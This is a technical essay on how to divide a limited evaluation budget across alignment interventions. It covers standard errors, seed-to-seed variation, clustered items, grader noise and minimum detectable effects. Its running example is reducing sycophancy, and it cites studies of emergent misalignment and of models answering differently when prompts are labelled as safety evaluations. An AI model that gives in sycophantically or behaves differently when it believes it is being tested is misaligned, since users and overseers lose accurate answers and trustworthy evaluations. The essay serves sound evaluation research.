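# Allocating a limited evaluation budget across alignment interventions: precision or breadth

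## The budget, the comparisons it can buy and the decisions they serve

An alignment intervention is a change that developers make to an AI model so that it behaves better, such as a training method, a different mix of training data, or a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user writes anything). To find out whether an intervention works, developers give the changed model test prompts, grade its answers, and compare the results with those of a model without the change. Training and grading cost money, and most teams have more ideas than they can afford to test thoroughly, so they have to choose between measuring a few interventions precisely and measuring many roughly. Clinical researchers, economists who run field experiments, and companies that test versions of a website face the same choice, and much of the useful statistics comes from them.

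Suppose a team wants to reduce sycophancy, which *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes as a model giving in to a user's beliefs when it should stand by the truth. The team's current model gives in on 30% of test prompts. The team has a list of candidate interventions and enough money for 12,000 graded responses.

### Basic terms

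An *item* is one test prompt, such as a message from a user who insists on a false date for a battle and asks the model to agree. A *response* is one graded answer to an item, scored 1 if the model gives in and 0 if it does not. We distinguish the two because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* points out that evaluators often ignore this. In the example, each model gives one response per item unless stated otherwise.

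An *arm* is one condition in the comparison. The *control* is the arm without an intervention, here the model that fails on 30% of items. With 12,000 responses, the team could run two arms (one intervention and the control) at 6,000 responses each, or twelve arms (eleven interventions and the control) at 1,000 each. The *effect* of an intervention, which the team can only estimate, is the true difference between its failure rate and the control's. An intervention that lowers the rate from 30% to 25% has an effect of 5 percentage points.

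A *training run* is one execution of a training method with one random seed, the number that determines the order of the data and other random choices in training. A second run with a different seed produces a different model, possibly with a different failure rate. If the team trained each of eleven interventions three times, its budget would have to cover 33 runs.

The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. For scores of 0 or 1, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the failure rate and n the number of independent items. At a failure rate of 30%, the variance p(1 − p) of a single response is 0.21, so the control's measured failure rate on 1,000 responses has a standard error of about 1.4 points. An estimated effect is the difference between two measured rates, and their variances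 add. With 1,000 responses in each arm, its standard error is √(2 × 0.21/1,000), or about 2.0 points. With 6,000 in each arm, it falls to 0.8. Halving the standard error takes four times as many responses.

These figures are simplified. They use a variance of 0.21 for every arm, although an arm that fails 25% of the time has a variance nearer 0.19. They also ignore the precision usually gained by giving all arms the same items and comparing the answers item by item, as Miller recommends. However, the figures may be too optimistic for small arms, because the formula relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. In *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against relying on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points, where it tends to understate the uncertainty. A team that split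 its 12,000 responses into a hundred arms of 120 would have fewer than that in each arm.

*Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size. Suppose that an intervention lowers the failure rate by 3 points, and that the team accepts the usual 5% risk of reporting an effect where none exists. The team would detect the improvement about 95% of the time with 6,000 responses per arm, but about 31% of the time with 1,000, so with the smaller sample it would usually report finding no effect.

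### The budget as a sum

The whole cost of a comparison fits on one line:

**budget = arms × training runs per arm × (cost of a run + items × responses per item × cost of a graded response)**

The bracket gives the cost of making and testing one model, and the terms outside it give the number of models. Because nearly all the terms are multiplied together, choices that look modest soon produce large totals. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each and five repetitions per item, which takes a million model calls for a single model.

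Testing more interventions raises the cost of training even if the total number of graded responses stays the same. Chen and colleagues trained each of their methods for about 30 minutes on a single H200, a data-centre GPU. Such a run costs $1.25 at $2.50 an hour, the rate that *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, uses for the older H100. Suppose that each graded response to a sycophancy item costs one cent, so that 12,000 cost $120. Training eleven interventions once each adds about $14. If the team instead tests 99 interventions and a control at 120 responses each, grading still costs $120, but training costs about $124. System-prompt interventions and unmodified controls have no training cost. The running example budgets for training separately, so the team can still collect 12,000 responses however many arms share them.

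One cent is plausible only for short answers and a cheap grader. PaperBench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to replicate published research, costs far more. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, each attempt to replicate a paper costs about $400, and grading it costs another $66 with a small model as judge or would cost about $830 with a larger one.

Agent tests, in which a model works through many steps with tools, are expensive enough to constrain even well-funded groups. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 per run. At that price, the 12,000 responses in the example would cost about $22,000. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that running each combination of model and benchmark eight times, to measure how much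 the scores vary, would raise the original bill to roughly $320,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight of these benchmarks at roughly $800. Testing eleven interventions and a control this way would cost about $9,600 for one pass.

The budget can also be measured in hours or model calls. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers said they now get days with a new model where they used to get weeks. Testers also often share a single access point with a usage cap, so their budget is the number of calls they can make before the release date. The same calculation applies with these units in place of dollars.

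### What breadth and precision can mean

"Breadth" most naturally means more interventions, as when the team in the example moves from two arms to twelve. It can also mean more behaviours. If the team wants to know whether its interventions also make the model more deceptive, it can test the models it has already trained on new items, with 500 items per behaviour for each of the twelve arms. Breadth can also mean applying the interventions to more target models. This takes more training than adding behaviours, because every training method needs a new run on the second model, which also needs its own control. The team would then have 24 arms, with 500 responses each. Chen and colleagues covered ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, using several small open models. All three kinds of breadth draw on the same budget of responses. Testing another intervention may reveal a better one, while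 testing another behaviour or target model shows how far a known intervention can be trusted.

A team can make a score more precise by adding items or by taking more responses per item. More items reduce the luck in which prompts the team happened to write, while more responses per item reduce only the randomness in the model's answers. In a worked example of Miller's, with items spread evenly from very easy to very hard, a second response to each item cuts the variance of the score by a third. Spending the same budget on twice as many items would cut it by half, so one response per item is the default where items are plentiful. Repeats make more sense when the stock of items is fixed or when the team wants to measure consistency. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when the standard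 is consistent success over eight runs.

The remaining way to increase precision is to add training runs, and neither more items nor more responses can substitute for them. A team that tests one trained model on 6,000 items learns a lot about that model but less about the method that produced it, because the random seed may have been lucky.

### The case for each

The argument for precision begins with the fact that most improvements are small. With 1,000 responses per arm, a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data at the usual standard) extends about 4 points either side of the estimate. An intervention that does nothing and one that removes an eighth of all sycophantic answers can then produce the same result. In Miller's invented example, one model beats another on two of three benchmarks, but when the error is calculated properly, only the other model's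 lead on the third is statistically significant. Miller also calculates that detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes about 1,000 items, even on the favorable assumptions that the same items are hard for both models and that their answers have no randomness. Teams that test many interventions with fewer items than that are often ranking them by noise. Whichever intervention they choose, someone will also have to report how well it works.

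Advocates of breadth can reply that measuring a mediocre intervention precisely does not improve it. Suppose that one candidate in ten cuts the failure rate by 10 points and the others do little. A team that spends its whole budget on one candidate has a 10% chance of picking a good one, while a team that tests eleven has a 69% chance of including at least one. The second team is unlikely to miss a 10-point effect, which is nearly five standard errors at 1,000 responses per arm. Rough measurement can also preserve more information than expected. Perlitz and colleagues, whose work the Hugging Face article describes, cut the computation for HELM, Stanford's broad benchmark of language models, by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking of models. It is uncertain how far this result applies to alignment interventions. For agent benchmarks, the article reports reductions by a factor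 of only 2 to 3.5, and variants of one intervention are probably harder to rank than the models on a public leaderboard because they are closer together.

### Three decisions, three criteria

Neither argument holds in general, because each depends on a different use for the results. *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice* (Kasy and Sautmann, 2021) distinguishes two such uses in economics. Academic researchers usually want to know whether a programme has a significant effect, and they design trials to estimate that effect well. A government or charity more often wants to know which of several programmes has the largest effect. Alignment teams face both questions, and a third that is closer to basic research.

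**Estimating one effect for a safety claim.** The team has chosen an intervention and must tell someone (a regulator, a customer, its own management) what it achieves. The criterion is power if the claim is only that the intervention works, and the width of the interval if the claim includes a size. Two arms of 6,000 responses suit this purpose. If the estimated effect were 5 points, the interval would run from 3.4 to 6.6, and the team could defend a claim that the intervention lowers the failure rate by at least 3 points. With 1,000 responses per arm, the interval would run from 1 to 9. Pilditch's software builds the width criterion into the test by stopping collection once the interval around a score is narrow enough. By default it uses a 97% interval, and he illustrates it with a width of 5 points. By the simple formula, estimating the control's 30% failure rate that precisely would take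 about 1,600 independent responses.

**Choosing the best of several interventions.** Which intervention, or "arm", the team chooses matters more here than the exact size of each effect. Harding and Kandasamy (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification*, set out the two usual criteria: the probability of picking an arm other than the best, and the expected gap in true effect between the best arm and the one picked. Minimising the expected gap is the same as maximising the expected true effect of the chosen arm.

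The two criteria can favor different designs. Suppose two interventions truly differ by half a point and each gets 1,000 responses. The team will pick the worse one about 40% of the time but lose only 0.2 points on average. If the gap is 5 points, it will err less than 1% of the time and lose 0.04 points on average. The average loss is highest in between, at a gap of about 2 points, where the team errs 16% of the time and loses 0.33 points. A team that cares about the model it will deploy should therefore judge a design by the expected true effect of the intervention it selects. If it mainly wants to name the right winner, it will use many of its responses on near-ties, where a wrong choice matters least. Harding and Kandasamy also include a penalty for every observation, and prove that when the gap is small enough relative to that penalty, the best policy is to guess.

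Planning an experiment around the decision it will inform can improve that decision considerably. In *Experimental Design for Policy Choice*, Higbee (2026) notes that most guidance on experiments aims at precise estimates, and shows how to plan an experiment's second stage around the decision that follows. He applied the method to data from Progresa, a programme that paid families whose children attended school, to choose the subsidies that would raise graduation most. He estimated that the new design cut the expected shortfall from the best possible policy by up to 70% compared with the original design, a gain of about 1.5 percentage points in graduation. That estimate depends on an economic model of how families respond, and Higbee was setting subsidy amounts along a continuous scale. A team choosing among eleven separate interventions can apply the same principle but can't count on a 70%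 reduction.

**Learning which kinds of intervention work.** A research group may care more about whether changes to training data generally beat system prompts than about which intervention wins this month. The criterion is then accuracy across all arms, including the weak ones, measured for example by the average squared error of the eleven estimated effects. An equal split of responses is a natural starting point. Testing more interventions also helps, because those tested are only a sample of their kind. Suppose the true effects of data changes have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the group has 4,000 responses to use on them. If it tests four data changes at 1,000 responses each, their average estimates the typical effect of a data change with a standard error of about 2.1 points, leaving aside noise in the control. Testing eight at 500 each would reduce the standard error to 1.6.

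A design that works well for picking the best intervention can work badly for understanding why others fail. Thompson sampling, a popular method for experiments that run in stages, gives each arm new observations in proportion to the current probability that it is the best. Kasy and Sautmann note that it soon almost stops collecting data on the weaker arms. A group that wants to explain the failures still needs data on those arms.

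## Measuring where the noise comes from

The standard errors calculated so far account for random variation in which items the team used and how the model answered them. A measured effect also depends on how the items are related, on the grader and, for a training method, on the random seed. Collecting more responses reduces only some of this noise, so a team should find out which source is largest before it spends its budget.

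### Five layers of noise

Items differ in difficulty. A model might hold firm about the date of a battle but give in easily about the merits of a user's poem, so a team that happened to write many prompts about poems would measure a higher failure rate. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), a study of emergent misalignment, gives an example of how much the choice of items can change a score. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. The group that discovered the effect found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions it had picked for their interesting answers, but only 6% on 48 questions it had fixed in advance.

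A single item can also dominate a small test. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, compared how models respond to prompts labeled as part of a safety evaluation and prompts without that label. One model gave 48 harmful answers in 840 responses, and 29 of the 48 came from one of the 20 items.

Many items share a source. A team may write ten scenarios by hand and have a language model produce a hundred variants of each. If the model under test gives in on one variant, it will probably give in on most of the others, so the hundredth variant adds little information. Schreiber and Goldstein built their benchmark of 240 prompts by having a language model expand human-written seeds.

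Responses vary even when the item stays the same. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran the same safety test five times on the same fine-tuned model and concluded that chance differences between runs could change a researcher's interpretation. Miller advises against reducing this noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, because a different temperature can produce different behaviour. Fraser and colleagues found that their Llama models were on average more harmful at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero. In one of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to zero makes the model certain to pass or certain to fail each item, which triples the variance between items. If the test needs only a one-word answer, Miller recommends using the model's probability for that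 word, which removes the response noise without changing the model.

Graders add two kinds of noise: random errors, which average out over many responses, and a consistent tendency to be strict or lenient, which doesn't. Schreiber and Goldstein had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the same completions more than once, and 94% of its scores were identical. Its agreement with another grader, GPT-4.1-mini, was only moderate, at 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Paying the same grader to score everything twice would therefore barely have improved the results.

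Changing the grader can change the conclusion. Burnat and Davidson had a second model, trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, re-grade 5,040 responses. Its agreement with the first grader ranged from −0.24 to 0.42 across the models tested, and most of the differences between model families were no longer statistically significant. Burnat and Davidson think the first grader measured whether the model had helped with a harmful task, while the second measured whether its answer contained unsafe material.

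Grader errors can distort a measured effect even when they are equally likely in both directions. Suppose a grader misses 10% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. A control with a true failure rate of 30% would be measured at 34%, and an improved model with a true rate of 25% would be measured at 30%. The 5-point effect would look like 4 points, and grading more responses would not correct it.

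The last layer is the training run, since models trained by the same method with different seeds can have different true failure rates.

### Adding the layers up

If the layers are independent, their variances add. Suppose an arm has R training runs and its test uses n different items from S sources, with N graded responses in total and G graders. Then:

**variance of the arm's score = run²/R + source²/S + item²/n + response²/N + grader²/G**

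Each word in the formula stands for the standard deviation (SD) that its layer contributes. "Run", for example, is the SD of the true failure rate across training runs. The formula leaves out interactions, such as an item that is hard only for models from certain seeds. The grader term is only a rough guide, since a team with one or two graders can hardly estimate it. A bias that affects all arms equally cancels when the team compares them.

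Each kind of spending increases some of the numbers under the fractions and not others.

| Extra spending | Noise it reduces | Noise it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More responses to the same items | Responses | Items, sources, grader, run |
| More items from the same sources | Items, responses | Sources, grader, run |
| Items from new sources | Sources, items, responses | Grader, run |
| Another grader | Grader | Items, sources, responses, run |
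| More training runs on the same items | Run, responses | Items, sources, grader |

In the running example, a single response has a variance of 0.21, or 2,100 squared percentage points. This combines the item and response layers. In Miller's worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly, a third of the variance comes from the items and two thirds from the responses. The same split here would give 700 for the items and 1,400 for the responses. For now, we assume that every item has its own source and that the grader is perfect.

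### Why a training method needs several runs

Suppose the true failure rate varies from run to run with an SD of 3 points. If the team trains one model and tests it on 500 items with one response each, the variance of the score is 3² + 2,100/500 = 13.2, so the standard error is 3.6 points. With 5,000 items, the second term almost disappears, but the standard error falls only to 3.1. If the team instead trains three models and divides 500 items among them, about 167 each, the variance is 3²/3 + 2,100/500 = 7.2 and the standard error is 2.7, so this design measures the method more precisely than one run with 5,000 items.

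This calculation holds only if the three models answer different items. If they all answered the same 167 items, they would share the sampling error from that smaller set, and the standard error would be 3.2.

All these figures describe the training method. If the team plans to deploy the exact model it tested, one run is enough, because users will get whatever effect the seed had on that model. Most conclusions about interventions also cover future training runs. A team that says "this data mix reduces sycophancy" expects the mix to work again on the next run, and the strength of the evidence for that depends on the number of runs.

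Ignoring variation between training runs produces false discoveries. Suppose a training method has no effect on average, and a team trains one model with it and compares that model with the unmodified control, using 1,000 responses from each. The usual test uses a standard error of 2.0 points for the effect, but the correct figure, which includes variation between seeds, is 3.6. The team would report a statistically significant effect 27% of the time instead of 5%. With 6,000 responses from each model, it would do so 60% of the time, because a larger sample is better at detecting the real difference that the seed made to that one model.

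The unmodified control adds no run noise here because it is a single fixed model. When the control is a training method, such as the team's current standard recipe, both arms vary with the seed. The standard error at 1,000 responses and one run each then rises to 4.7 points.

### How many items to give each run

More runs cost money that could have paid for items, so there is a best balance between the two. Let each run be tested on m items of its own. With R runs, the variance of the arm's score is (run² + item²/m)/R. In this calculation, "item" is the SD of one response to a new item, which is √2,100, or about 46 points. A budget B pays for B/(cost of run + m × cost of item) runs. Substituting this for R gives:

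variance = (run² + item²/m) × (cost of run + m × cost of item)/B

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on m. One, run² × cost of item × m, grows with the number of items per run. The other, item² × cost of run/m, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

**best items per run = √(cost of run / cost of item) × (item SD / run SD)**

The best number of items per run doesn't depend on the budget, so a team with more money should train more models and test each on the same number of items. With the costs used earlier, $1.25 for a training run and one cent for a graded response, the square root of the cost ratio is about 11. The ratio of the SDs is about 15, so the best number is about 170 items per run.

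| Run-to-run SD | Best items per run at $1.25 a run | Best items per run at $100 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 510 | 4,600 |
| 3 points | 170 | 1,500 |
| 5 points | 100 | 920 |

For the team with 12,000 responses and twelve arms, this means dividing each intervention's 1,000 responses among about six runs. Training the eleven interventions then costs about $82 instead of $14, and the standard error of each effect falls from 3.6 points to 2.4. Spending the extra money on responses would reduce the error far less. An arm with six runs costs about $17.50, and its score has a standard error of 1.9 points. The same money would cover a single run evaluated on about 1,600 items, but the standard error would still be 3.2 points.

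Teams need some judgement when applying the formula at the extremes. With one run per arm, a team can't measure run-to-run variation, so it should train at least two models per arm even when runs are expensive. System prompts have no training run, but results can vary with their wording in a similar way. To claim that telling a model to resist social pressure reduces sycophancy, and not just that one wording of the instruction does, a team should test several versions.

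### Measured variation between seeds

Few alignment papers report enough runs to estimate the run SD, but those that do suggest that it is often as large as the effects under study. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on two harmless instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and measured how often the fine-tuned models complied with 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the compliance rate ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. Five draws from a bell curve typically span about 2.3 SDs, so this 9-point range corresponds to an SD of roughly 4 points, part of which is response noise. Other combinations varied less. Fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful in every case, so the main finding did not depend on the seed. Comparisons between temperatures were less reliable, because the ranges for different seeds overlapped.

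Schreiber and Goldstein's results show that a conclusion drawn from one seed can change with another. They fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code with two seeds each and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Two of the twelve models became significantly misaligned with one seed, and five did with the other. The alignment score of Llama-3.1-70B fell by 1.0 on a ten-point scale in one run, which was not significant, and by a significant 2.1 in the other.

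Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training before misalignment appears, but the right stopping point also depended on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A team that had chosen the stopping point based on the first run would have trained the second model for too long.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a larger figure outside alignment. Three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model on reasoning data, identical apart from the seed, gave average scores with an SD of 4.4 points. The variation differed greatly across behaviours. All three models always reasoned in Greek, as intended, but the share of answers missing the required final line ranged from 3% to 41%. A team that measures several behaviours should therefore estimate the run SD for each.

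The 3 points assumed in the running example are consistent with these results. But none of the three papers tested a method for reducing sycophancy, so a team testing one would need its own estimate.

### Giving every arm the same items

When two arms answer the same items, a difficult set of prompts raises both failure rates, and much of that shared luck disappears from the difference. Miller expresses the saving as follows, where x is an arm's failure probability on each item and n is the number of items:

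**paired variance = unpaired variance − 2 × Cov(x for arm A, x for arm B)/n**

The covariance is large when the same items are hard for both arms, which is likely because an intervention and its control usually start from the same model. The team subtracts one arm's score from the other's on each item and calculates the standard error from these differences.

In Miller's example, item difficulty is spread evenly, the correlation between the two models is 0.5 and the responses have no randomness. He says pairing then cuts the variance by a third, but his formula gives a half (1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12). With this correction, the estimated number of items needed to detect a 3-point difference falls from about 970 to about 730.

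The saving is smaller when each model gives one random response per item, because pairing can't remove the randomness of the responses. In the running example, only a third of the variance comes from the items. With a correlation of 0.9 between the arms, pairing would reduce the standard error of an effect at 1,000 responses per arm from 2.05 to 1.7 points. Collecting 43% more responses would achieve the same reduction, but pairing adds no cost. Pairing doesn't reduce the variance between training runs, so with one run and a run SD of 3 points, it only lowers the standard error from 3.6 to 3.5.

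A team can combine pairing with different items for each run by dividing the 1,000 items into six blocks. In every intervention arm, the first model answers the first block, the second model answers the second block, and so on. The control answers all 1,000. Each intervention is then tested on the same items as the control, and no item is used twice within an arm.

### Items that share a source

Ordinary standard errors are too small when items come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage or many variants of one scenario. The usual remedy is a clustered standard error. To compute it, the team takes every pair of items in the same cluster and multiplies their deviations from the average score. It adds up these products, divides the sum by n² and adds the result to the ordinary variance. If items in a cluster tend to succeed and fail together, the products are mostly positive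 and the standard error grows.

Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on existing benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44, so the questions provided about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test with about three questions per passage, the two standard errors differed by only 10%.

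Clustering can also guide the purchase of items. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a standard formula from survey sampling, the design effect. It gives the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

**design effect = 1 + (V − 1)ρ**

V is the number of items per source, and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between sources. Qiu drew sets of 100 maths problems from a benchmark that contains many variants of each template, and measured how much a small model's score varied between sets. The SD was 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, 3.9 with 50 templates, 6.6 with 20 and 9.2 with 10. With 10 templates, nominal 95% intervals that ignored the clustering contained the true score only 51% of the time.

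Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance in that benchmark. With ρ at 0.74 and ten variants per template, the design effect is 7.7, so 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Going from five to ten variants per template lowers the SD by only about 2%.

Sources matter much less when the items within each one are varied. Qiu also examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, using published results for 129 systems. Repositories typically explained about 3% of the variance. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of from the whole set raised the SD from 7.1 points to 9.0, which made the 40 tasks about as informative as 26 tasks drawn from all 12. Sycophancy prompts that a language model generated from a few scenarios are probably more like the maths templates, but a team can check by calculating ρ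 from its own results.

Clustered errors become unreliable when there are few clusters. Qiu computed 95% intervals by resampling whole repositories. With two repositories, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With one, they never did, because a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ. Widening the ordinary interval using a ρ taken from earlier results on other systems raised coverage to about 95%.

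A training run is also a cluster, because all the responses from one model are affected by the same training seed. In the running example, ρ for runs is only 9/2,109, or 0.4%, but with 1,000 responses per run the design effect is 5.3.

### New items, new wordings or repeats

Once a team has chosen its sources, it can use its remaining responses to test new items or repeat old ones. New items usually reduce the variance more (see the previous section). In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) viewed repeats more favourably because they asked a different question. For each of 16 model configurations, they took five recorded outputs for each of 880 coding tasks and estimated the average over those 4,400 outputs from a sample of 1,100. Their design used one output from every task and a second from 220 randomly chosen tasks. It gave narrower 95% intervals than a random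 sample of the same size in 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

Covering every task removes the error from sampling tasks, and the 220 repeats show how much outputs vary on the same task. The advantage depended on the setting. At smaller budgets, where the design skipped some tasks so that it could repeat others, its intervals were typically about 30% wider than those from random sampling. On agent tasks with up to two attempts, it gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 comparisons.

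These intervals describe a fixed list of tasks. That suits a company that must pass a set test, but a team studying sycophancy in general has only a sample of the prompts users might write. The uncertainty from that sample remains even if the team measures the list perfectly, so the team should still prefer new items.

Prompt wording can create the same problem as a shared template. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, studied market research in which language models play shoppers. They split 50 paraphrases of one message about buying sneakers into two groups and tested whether the simulated shoppers preferred one group of paraphrases to the other. Since both groups advertised the same product, a test at the 5% level should have found a difference about 5% of the time. With 50 shoppers, a standard paired test found a difference more than half the time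 for most of the ten models. A given wording pushed many shoppers in the same direction, so their answers were not independent.

Helm and Priebe solve this by averaging over the shoppers for each wording and treating the wordings as the observations. They compared ways of dividing the same budget between wordings and repeats, with 50 shoppers in each case. For Qwen3-32B, one of the larger models, the test detected the difference between sneakers and boots 90% of the time with 20 wordings and 5 repeats of each, but 29% of the time with 5 wordings and 20 repeats of each.

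Part of that gap comes from their significance test, which flips the signs of the differences between wordings. Five wordings allow only 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest exact p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%, and no result can pass a 5% threshold. The general advice still follows from the variance formula, because more repeats can't reduce the noise from a shared wording. If all the items in a sycophancy test express the user's disagreement with the same sentence, that sentence is a source with S = 1.

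### Intervals for small samples

Bowyer and colleagues tested the standard 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, by simulating evaluations whose true success rates they knew. With 100 independent items, the intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse with smaller samples and with bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed data.

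The standard interval fails most obviously near 0% and 100%, where a successful safety intervention should end up. If a model gives in on none of 50 items, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, which was designed for proportions, runs from 0% to 7%. Away from the extremes the difference is small. For 36 failures in 120 responses (30%), the standard interval is 21.8% to 38.2% and the Wilson interval is 22.5% to 38.7%, so the standard interval is wide but not badly wrong.

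Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for a single model. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every failure rate is equally likely. After f failures in n responses, the updated distribution of the failure rate is Beta(1 + f, 1 + n − f), and its middle 95% is the interval. To compare two arms, the team draws a few thousand values from each arm's distribution and computes the differences. The share of draws in which the intervention has the lower failure rate estimates the probability that it is better.

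Clustered and paired data need more elaborate methods. In the simulations with clustered items, clustered standard errors also failed on small samples, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave accurate intervals. Bowyer and colleagues tested the usual objection to Bayesian methods, that the starting assumption affects the answer. When the true success rates did not match their assumption, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the standard ones. None of these methods corrects for a missing run layer, because data from one trained model contains no information about other seeds.

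### When a pilot is worth its cost

All the formulas in this section need estimates of the noise, and obtaining those estimates uses part of the budget. Qiu's pilot on the maths benchmark used 2,560 model calls to estimate ρ, while the evaluation it was meant to plan needed only 1,600. A pilot of that size is worth running only if the team uses the estimate for many evaluations, but a smaller one may not be informative enough. With 15 source questions, the predicted increase in SD from using 10 templates was usually within 16% of the measured one, but with six questions it could be 38% too low. On SWE-bench, where results for earlier systems were already public, data from three of them gave a median error of 1% and required no new runs.

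Burnat and Davidson used their 20 items as a pilot to forecast how many items a larger study would need. The forecasts ranged from 103 to 884, depending on the comparison. The pair had planned 480 items, enough for three of the four comparisons. Forecasts from 20 items are uncertain, but these suggested that the fourth comparison, one of the study's main questions, might need almost twice the planned budget.

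Run-to-run variation is the hardest source of noise to estimate in a small pilot. The three runs in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* gave an SD of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. A team testing many interventions can get a more precise estimate by pooling the run variance across them. If it trains each of eleven interventions three times and the run SD is about the same for all, an estimate of 3 points would have a 95% interval from 2.3 to 4.2. The team should first subtract the response noise from the variance it observes between runs. With 500 shared items per model, response noise alone produces an SD of 1.7 points, so a true run SD of 3 would appear as 3.4. The team can then use the run SD from its main experiment to plan the next one, without a separate pilot.

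## Calculating what a budget can detect as comparisons are added

Before collecting any responses, a team that has estimated its noise can calculate the smallest effect a design would reliably detect. That effect size depends on how many interventions share the budget and how strictly the team guards against false positives.

### From the standard error to the minimum detectable effect

The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a design detects with a stated power, here 80%. Its derivation starts with an intervention that does nothing. The estimated effect of that intervention still varies around zero, in a bell curve whose standard deviation is the standard error. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, which covers harm as well as benefit, an estimate is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because only 5% of the curve lies that far out. With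 1,000 responses in each arm, the standard error of the estimated effect is 2.05 points, so the threshold for significance is 4.0 points.

Now suppose that the intervention works. Its estimates vary around the true effect, and the team wants 80% of them to pass the threshold. In a bell curve, 80% of the area lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. The true effect must therefore lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold:

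**minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error of the effect**

With 1,000 responses per arm, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 2.05, or 5.7 points. This is larger than the significance threshold of 4.0 points, which applies to the observed difference rather than the true effect. An observed difference of 4.1 points is significant, but an intervention whose true effect is 4.0 points will miss the threshold about half the time.

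Miller gives the same formula with separate terms for item and response variance, so a team can calculate the gain from sampling more answers per question. In his example of a test with 198 questions, sampling ten answers to each question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Sampling one answer to each of 1,980 different questions would use the same number of responses and lower it to about 4.2, if the team could find that many questions.

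### Dividing 12,000 responses

The table applies the formula to the running example, with the responses divided equally among the control and the interventions. The last column uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 interventions, each comparison uses a 0.25% level, so 3.02 replaces 1.96 in the formula.

| Interventions | Responses per arm | Standard error of an effect | Minimum detectable effect | With Bonferroni correction |
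|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 0.84 points | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1.45 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 11 | 1,000 | 2.05 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 571 | 2.71 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| 60 | 197 | 4.62 | 12.9 | 19.3 |

With 60 interventions and a correction, the team could reliably detect only an intervention that removed almost two thirds of all sycophantic answers.

These figures again use a variance of 0.21 for every arm. Allowing for the lower variance of an improved model would reduce the 19.3 to about 17 and the 12.9 to about 12, but would change the figures for five interventions by only about 0.1. The table also assumes unrelated items, a perfect grader and no variation between training runs. For eleven interventions, pairing the items as described earlier would lower the 5.7 to 4.8. Training each intervention once, with the earlier run SD of 3 points, would raise the 5.7 to 10.2 if the control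 is the fixed, unmodified model, and to 13.2 if the control also comes from a single new training run.

When a design is too complicated for the formula, the team can estimate its power by simulation. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. The team generates artificial results with an assumed effect and realistic noise, applies the test it plans to use, and repeats this thousands of times. The estimated power is the share of repetitions in which the test finds a significant effect in the right direction.

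### The two costs of another arm

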